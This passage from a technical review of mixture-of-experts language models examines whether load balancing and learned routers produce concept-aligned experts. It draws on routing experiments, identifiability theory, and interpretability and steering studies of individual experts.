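A balance loss pushes the router to give every expert an equal share of the tokens, regardless of the groups in the data. Suppose a text contains three concepts, A, B and C, which cover 70%, 20% and 10% of its tokens, and a layer has four experts with one active per token. Under perfect balance, each expert gets 25% of the tokens. Concept A is too large for two experts and too small to fill three, so at least one expert has to mix A with another concept.

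| Arrangement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Tokens that belong to their expert's main concept | Balance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per concept | A 70% | B 20% | C 10% | Unused | 100% | 2.16 |
| A split in two | A 35% | A 35% | B 20% | C 10% | 100% | 1.18 |
| Equal loads, least mixing | A 25% | A 25% | A 20%, C 5% | B 20%, C 5% | 90% | 1 |
| Equal loads, C kept together | A 25% | A 25% | A 20%, B 5% | B 15%, C 10% | 85% | 1 |

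The last column shows the balance loss without its constant α, assuming that the router's average probabilities equal the loads. With equal loads, the arrangement with the least mixing has no expert for the rarest concept, C. Half of C's tokens go to an expert that mostly handles A, and the other half go to one that mostly handles B.

The balance loss does not enforce equal loads, so a router can keep unequal groups if they improve prediction enough. At α = 0.01, using one expert per concept adds 0.0116 to the loss compared with perfect balance. The cleaner groups make up for this if they lower perplexity by at least about 1.2%. Splitting A in two keeps the groups just as clean and adds only 0.0018, which a perplexity reduction of about 0.2% would offset.

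At α = 0.1, the best setting for Switch on Reddit, the same arrangements would have to lower perplexity by about 11% and 1.8%, respectively. The whole layer of 64 experts lowered it there by only 5%. Strong balancing could therefore prevent the router from using one expert per concept, even if that grouping were useful, while still allowing milder imbalances.

More experts can reduce the conflict. With ten experts, each gets 10% of the tokens, so A could fill seven, B two and C one, and no expert would mix concepts. But real texts contain many concepts that are rarer than any expert's share. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates eight of its 128 experts per token, so under equal load each expert processes 8/128, or 6.25%, of all tokens. A concept that covers 1% of the text could then make up at most 16% of any expert's tokens. No expert could be devoted to that concept alone, though the concept could still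 have a distinctive combination of experts.

### Purity and utilization in a controlled test

Falke and colleagues designed their routing testbed so that a router could load its experts equally and still group the text correctly. The text comes in equal parts from eight languages, including Thai and Hebrew. The model has 32 experts in a single layer, with four active per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions with different balancing methods and strengths, each on about 10.5 billion tokens.

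They measured specialization by routing purity, the average share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language. They also measured how evenly the model uses its experts:

utilization = Σ min(fᵢ, 1/N),

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and the sum runs over all N experts. Utilization is 1 when loads are equal and falls when some experts receive less than their share. In the example with three concepts, it would be 0.55 with one expert per concept, 0.8 with A split in two and 1 with equal loads.

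When balancing applied to one sequence at a time, weakening it raised purity and lowered utilization in a nearly linear trade-off. Each sequence is in a single language, so balancing within sequences pushes every language, such as Thai or Hebrew, onto all 32 experts.

The conflict eased as Falke and colleagues balanced over more sequences, up to the whole batch of 64. A batch contains all the languages, so four experts can take all the Thai text and another four all the Hebrew text while the totals stay even. The best models then had both high purity and high utilization, and they predicted text better. Which of four balancing methods they used mattered much less than the number of sequences. Falke and colleagues point out that many public training frameworks balance only over the tokens on one device, which in large runs may be a single sequence.

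This advantage disappeared when each expert could process only a limited number of tokens. If experts drop tokens beyond their capacity, a group that takes all the Thai text will drop many tokens whenever a device holds a Thai sequence. Under strict limits, the lowest loss came from strong balancing within each sequence, which prevents both dropping and specialization.

Falke and colleagues also used the testbed to compare learned routing with routing by the known groups. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the worst loss. Fully learned routing did better, but the best results came from a mixed rule that fixed the experts for about half of the tokens and let the router choose for the rest. The fixed tokens were those whose language a classifier could identify most confidently from the token alone. Digits, punctuation and names occur in many languages, and routing them by language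 forces each language's experts to learn them separately. This may also partly explain why strict language routing did poorly in Fan and colleagues' models.

High purity here does not mean that experts are concept-aligned. Because the languages have different scripts, a router could reach high purity with a learned table of which tokens are Thai and which are Hebrew.

The single layer is also a simplification, since in a model with eight layers, four of them with experts, purity was low in the first expert layer and high in the last. The main pattern held when the number of experts did not match the number of languages, for example with 32 experts and seven languages. With smaller and more numerous experts, loss was lowest at a somewhat lower utilization, so balanced loads seem to matter less in that setting.

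To test a more realistic case, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data and balanced expert load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in all three cases, but balancing over more sequences lowered the loss, especially on specialized text such as mathematics. They interpret the lower loss as a sign of better specialization. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but the evidence is indirect because ordinary training data have no known groups against which to measure purity.

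### What happens without balancing

If balancing mainly broke up useful groups, removing it should improve prediction. On Reddit the opposite happened. Roller and colleagues trained Switch with 64 experts at five strengths of the balance loss:

| Weight of the balance loss | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.80 |
| 0.01 | 23.95 |
| 0.05 | 23.68 |
| 0.1 | 23.65 |
| 0.5 | 23.68 |

The weakest balance loss gave about three quarters of the total improvement, which suggests that the main benefit comes from keeping experts in use, and that requires only rough balance. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.5 had almost no further effect. If the router had found valuable groups of unequal size, such strong balancing should have damaged them and raised perplexity. Either few such groups existed or the router did not find them at any setting, and perplexity alone can't show which.

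In Fan and colleagues' sequence-level model, by contrast, removing the balance loss hardly changed perplexity, even though experts collapsed in some layers. The experiment could not have shown much harm, because even a complete collapse would have left the same two experts processing everything. The model would then have been roughly a dense model of double width, whose perplexity was only about 0.16 higher. Fan and colleagues also set no capacity limit, so heavily used experts did not have to drop any tokens.

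Both results are consistent with the view that collapse removes most of the benefit a model would otherwise get from its experts, which was 1.25 in perplexity on Reddit but very little in Fan and colleagues' model.

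## What equal loss does and does not show about concepts

The results so far suggest a sceptical argument about learned routers:

1. A model with an untrained router predicts text as well as one with a learned router.
2. An untrained router does not sort text by concept.
3. If a learned router sorted text by useful concepts, its model would predict better than a model whose router did not.

If all three premises are true, learned routers do not sort text by useful concepts.

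The argument from equal loss is strongest when the untrained router is a random token hash and the conclusion is only about prediction. In Roller and colleagues' Reddit models with 64 experts, a random hash table did better than a well-tuned Switch. Any concepts Switch's router may have found gave its model no net predictive advantage over arbitrary groups of tokens. The broader conclusion that the router found no concepts is much harder to defend.

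### Equal losses can hide a better assignment

The losses are equal only in some models. Hashing did best in models with one expert layer, but generally came last in Clark and colleagues' models, which had experts in every other layer. A frozen router did not beat a dense model when there were 1,024 tiny experts per layer.

Equal loss means that two whole training procedures performed equally well, but their final assignments may still differ in quality. A learned router can find a better assignment than a random table but lose the benefit by changing it throughout training. Dai and colleagues' BASE model, for example, did worse than a random hash, but did better than the hash when they froze an imitation of its router early in training. The imitation used only the token's identity, so the useful structure was word lists rather than concepts.

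### Frozen routers may sort text by concept

A random token table cannot sort text by concept, but a frozen random router might, because earlier layers can adjust the hidden states until it produces nearly the same scores as a learned router. If the frozen and learned routers have equal loss, it is possible that both sort text by concept or that neither does.

This makes it hard to find an untrained router that satisfies both of the first two premises. Token hashes contain no concepts, but they fell behind learned routers in models with many expert layers. Frozen routers stayed close to learned ones in 12-layer models with experts in every layer, but they may contain concepts.

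### Grouping by concept may not help prediction

The third premise depends on the assumption that sending inputs to experts by concept improves prediction. But an expert can use a concept without specializing in it, because the hidden state it receives already reflects the context. Separate experts for two concepts help only if one expert lacks the capacity for both, or if learning one interferes with learning the other.

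The evidence on whether grouping related tokens helps is mixed. Perplexity rose when Roller and colleagues gave each expert a cluster of similar tokens, and Wang and Lei's text model gained nothing from branches that had clearly specialized by source. But when Falke and colleagues fixed the experts only for tokens clearly tied to one language, the rule worked so well that they use it as an upper bound when comparing learned routers. Routing every token by language gave the worst loss. Even when the groups reflect real differences, then, whether grouping helps depends on which tokens the router groups.

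If grouping by some concept brings no benefit, equal loss is no evidence about whether a router groups by it.

### A lower loss would not prove concepts either

In Roller and colleagues' experiments, the lowest perplexity came from a random table that contained no concepts but leaked the next token. On Dikkala and colleagues' synthetic data with 128 atoms, training the router lowered the loss, but the trained router was no more selective about the atoms than a shuffled copy of itself.

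Ternovtsii and Bilak's results give another reason for caution. Their ordinary linear router beat their best cosine router, but it had 8.39 million routing parameters to the cosine router's 1.57 million. Widening the cosine router to about the same size closed two thirds of the gap, so most of the advantage came from size. A larger router might find more concepts, or it might only make finer distinctions that nobody could name. The linear router also did no better on three multiple-choice tests, though these are weak evidence because all the models scored near chance.

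### Different experts can give the same predictions

In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study the gap between accurate prediction and accurate recovery of the experts. They assume a true mixture of k experts generated the data. For each input, a router activates K of them and assigns each active expert a probability. The response is the prediction of one active expert, drawn with these probabilities, plus normally distributed noise. The task is to estimate the individual experts from inputs and responses alone.

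For example, suppose two experts are active with equal probability and predict 0.1 and −0.1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The responses have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. Two experts that predict 0.141 and −0.071, and are active with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, give the same mean and variance. The two mixtures differ only in finer details of the distribution, so telling them apart takes a very large number of observations, even though the second pair's predictions are about 40% larger and 30% smaller in magnitude than the first pair's.

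The paper measures how different the experts are by Δ, the smallest average distance between the predictions of any two. With n observations, the error in the predicted distribution shrinks at a rate of √(log n / n), whatever the value of Δ. When at least two experts are active, the bound on the error in the individual experts is proportional to

Δ^−(2K−2) √(log n / n).

Halving Δ multiplies this bound by 4 if two experts are active and by about 16,000 if eight are. The bound applies only to inputs that activate the expert, and only to combinations of active experts that occur often enough.

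With one active expert, as in Switch and the original hash layer, the factor with Δ disappears because each response comes from a single expert. But the guarantee concerns only the function the model applies to each input. If two experts compute the same function on some inputs, the router can divide those inputs between them in any way without changing a prediction. Accurate prediction therefore does not determine the assignment.

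The theory assumes a known number of experts, a known noise variance, and smooth experts, which excludes most networks with ReLU units. It also assumes the best possible fit to the data, which gradient descent may not find. Unlike the model in the theory, language models add their experts' outputs instead of drawing one at random. Nguyen and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the error, so recovery may be easier than the formula suggests. The paper contains no experiments on language models.

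Ternovtsii and Bilak looked for the same gap in trained models. They compared two training runs with different random seeds for each of two learned-router designs. Each expert has one hidden unit, so it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. For each expert, they listed the 20 tokens whose scores its vector raised the most, then searched the other run for the expert with the most similar list.

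The best matches had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.15 in one design and 0.13 in the other, so they shared about five of their 20 tokens. The output vectors were no more alike than random vectors. The paper concludes that the runs developed partly similar functions through entirely different weights.

It puts the overlap at about 500 times the random level of 0.0003, but 0.0003 is the expected overlap of a single random pair, while the measured overlap is the best of 1,024. If the lists were drawn at random from the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the best match would usually share one token, for an overlap of about 0.03, so the measured overlap is closer to five times chance. The difference in weights is unsurprising, because even dense networks trained from different seeds can represent the same information along different directions.

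Still, the two runs of each design reached similar perplexities even though their experts matched only partly, so perplexity did not determine what individual experts learned. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared runs this way only for learned routers, although they had also trained a model with a frozen router.

### Routing changes with a word's meaning

Four other studies measure specialization directly instead of inferring it from the loss, but none of them made the same measurements on a token-hash or frozen-router model.

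In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether routing depends on meaning in six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. They first compared about 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word. The word had the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, as with "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In a second test, they replaced one word in a sentence with either a close equivalent or a less similar word, such as "splendid" or "notable" for "glorious".

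If two tokens share o of their k active experts, out of N in total, the score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

This score is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for uniformly random ones. DeepSeek-R1 activates eight of 256 routed experts, so two tokens that share five experts have a score of (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

In both tests, all six models used more similar sets of experts when the meaning stayed the same. The differences were statistically significant but small, well under 0.1 on this scale, and generally largest in the middle layers. Popular experts are unlikely to explain the differences, because such experts would raise the overlap in both conditions. But sentences that use a word in the same sense may also resemble each other in topic or grammar, so the first test doesn't fully isolate meaning. The second test avoids this problem by keeping the rest of the sentence fixed.

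Olson and colleagues also suggest that DeepSeek-R1's experts specialize by thought process. A feature that was active on "Wait" was also active on "probably" and "attempt", and the model often sent these tokens to the same few experts. But the paper's tables weaken this interpretation, because the model may simply use expert 136 often for all sorts of tokens. That expert is among the five most frequent for eight of the ten tokens listed for this feature, and for all ten listed for an unrelated feature found through the token "UUID".

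### Similar hidden states share experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialization comes from the arrangement of the hidden states and not from the router. A router with matrix P gives the scores Ph, and for any two tokens

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖.

Here Π keeps only the main directions of the hidden states, and ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in those directions. The last term is small if the main directions capture nearly all of the difference between the tokens. Two tokens with similar hidden states then get similar scores, and usually the same experts.

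Measurements on five pretrained models confirmed this pattern, but also showed that very different hidden states can get similar scores. These results therefore support only the "sufficient" part of the claim in the paper's abstract that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use.

The router still matters because P determines which differences between hidden states affect the scores. Wang and colleagues found that trained routers align with the main directions of ordinary text. When they shuffled or reversed the tokens, this alignment weakened and the routers became less confident.

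Their second result concerns load balancing. They write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens in the batch and the individual parts ξ average to zero. The simplified balance loss is the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and 1/N. When the scores are small, a softmax is approximately linear:

softmax(z)ᵢ ≈ 1/N + (zᵢ − z̄)/N,

where z̄ is the average score. Averaging over the batch cancels the individual parts. If s = Pμ are the scores from the shared part, the loss is then approximately

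Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / N².

This is near zero only if the shared part gives every expert nearly the same score and so doesn't affect the choice between them. With four experts and shared scores of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, the average probabilities are about 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.225. Minimizing the loss removes these differences.

Whether this harms specialization depends on the mix of subjects in the batch. If a batch contains only medical text, the shared part includes the features common to medical text, and balancing reduces the router's use of them. In a batch with many subjects, the features that distinguish medical text are in the individual parts, so the router can still use them. Wang and colleagues suggest this could explain why balancing over small batches removes specialization. It also fits the result from the language testbed, where balancing over more sequences raised purity.

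The theorem covers only small scores and a router trained on the balance loss alone, so the authors expect ordinary training to weaken shared directions without removing them. They saw this weakening in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balance loss, but not in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, which were trained without one. Those two models also used a different optimizer, so the balance loss may not explain the difference.

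To test whether people could interpret the routing, Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, which was no more than the overlap between solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to one problem by the same model overlapped much more. So the model that wrote a solution affected routing about as much as the problem did. The test can't rule out experts for mathematics in general, since every text was mathematical.

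The result can also depend on when researchers measure it. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Its choice of experts for the two texts diverged once it began to answer.

### One expert, many unrelated features

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated features, rather than one coherent domain such as medicine, as specialization is commonly pictured. They tested this in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as words for electronic components.

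For each expert, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the active features whether the router would select that expert. They scored the predictions by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted selections that were correct) and recall (the share of actual selections that the classifier predicted).

| Information used to predict the expert | F1, OLMoE, layer 11 | F1, gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
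|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Previous and current token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest coordinates of the hidden state | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The features predicted routing much better than token identity did, especially in gpt-oss-20b. The gap was smaller nearer the input. In layer 4 of that model, token identity scored 0.472 and the features scored 0.569. This agrees with the overlap measurements in Qwen3.5, where routing was most like a lookup table in the early layers.

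No single feature was enough. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 rose from 0.280 with one active feature per token to 0.617 with eight and 0.789 with 128.

Lasy and colleagues then had a language model describe each expert, using examples of its most relevant features. A second language model used the description to predict whether the expert would be active in new passages. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens. Always predicting that the expert was active would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, slightly fewer than half of the positive predictions were correct. The descriptions therefore explain some of the routing but leave much of it unexplained.

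One expert's description covers words for injuries, names of electronic components, the ends of brand names, and technical notation. To measure this variety, the researchers sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Features from a single domain would fall into 1 cluster, and features assigned at random to equal-sized clusters would fall into about 16.6. The real clusters vary in size, which lowers the random figure, so the experts may be even less coherent than this comparison suggests.

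One possible reason the paper gives for such mixtures is that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Another is that balancing over small batches forces the router to spread a single topic over many experts. The first reason is consistent with Roller and colleagues' finding that models did worse when similar tokens went to the same expert.

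An expert that receives inputs about bruises and resistors is not concept-aligned, because no single property covers both. But the router responds to properties that people can name. The sceptical conclusion is therefore more plausible if it means that experts don't match concepts one to one than if it means that routing is unrelated to concepts.

### Changing an expert changes the words

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) looked more closely at their models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer, again by listing the tokens that each expert's output vector promotes. They judged that about 15% of experts had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words for earlier and later times, and that another 65% mixed several themes. Most of the rest handled very common tokens and formatting marks, or turned one kind of content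 into another, such as verb stems into suffixes.

They then changed the routing or the experts while the model ran. Pushing tokens toward an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking one time expert lowered that probability by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and linking words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Replacing the geography expert's output vector cut the probability of place names by 46% and left control prompts unchanged.

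As a control, the researchers blocked random experts and saw no effect. But a random expert out of 1,024 is rarely active, so blocking it would usually do nothing even if experts had no themes. Blocking a different active expert would have been a better control. The replacement result is also largely expected, since removing a vector that promotes place names should make place names less likely. These interventions confirm what the experts output, but they provide less evidence about which inputs the router sends to the same expert.

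The "bank" example bears more directly on the inputs. In "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", the model chose four experts for "bank" each time, and only one was the same, an overlap of 14.3%. Within the same layer, the model then updated the hidden state and chose experts two more times, with overlaps of 14.3% and 33.3%. The paper calls this routing "genuinely semantic", but a single pair of phrases can't show whether the choice of experts changed because of the word's meaning or because of some other difference in context. That requires a comparison with two phrases that use "bank" in the same sense, as in the tests by Olson and colleagues.

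Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router. The authors acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger models or larger experts.

### What the missing controls would probably show

These studies establish that learned routers respond to context and to features with recognizable meanings. They do not establish how much of this comes from training the router. Without running the controls, one can still work out roughly what to expect from them:

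| Measurement | Random token hash | Frozen random router |
|---|---|---|
| Expert overlap for one word in two senses | Always complete, so no effect of meaning | Probably higher when the sense is the same |
| Similar hidden states get the same experts | Only if the token is the same | Usually, by the same inequality |
| Predicting experts from features | Token identity predicts them perfectly | Probably works, and needs many features |
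| Blocking or rewriting an expert | Could change related words | Could change related words |

A frozen router would probably resemble a learned one on most of these measurements, because both compute linear scores from the hidden state. Each score is roughly a sum over the active features, and a random row of the router's matrix gives nearly every feature some weight. We would therefore expect even an untrained router to depend on many unrelated features. The moderate coherence in *RouterInterp* could also arise without training the router if related features point in similar directions.

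The useful measure is the difference between a learned router's result and a frozen router's result on the same measurement. Ternovtsii and Bilak could calculate it with little extra work, because they have already trained both kinds of model with the same experts and data.
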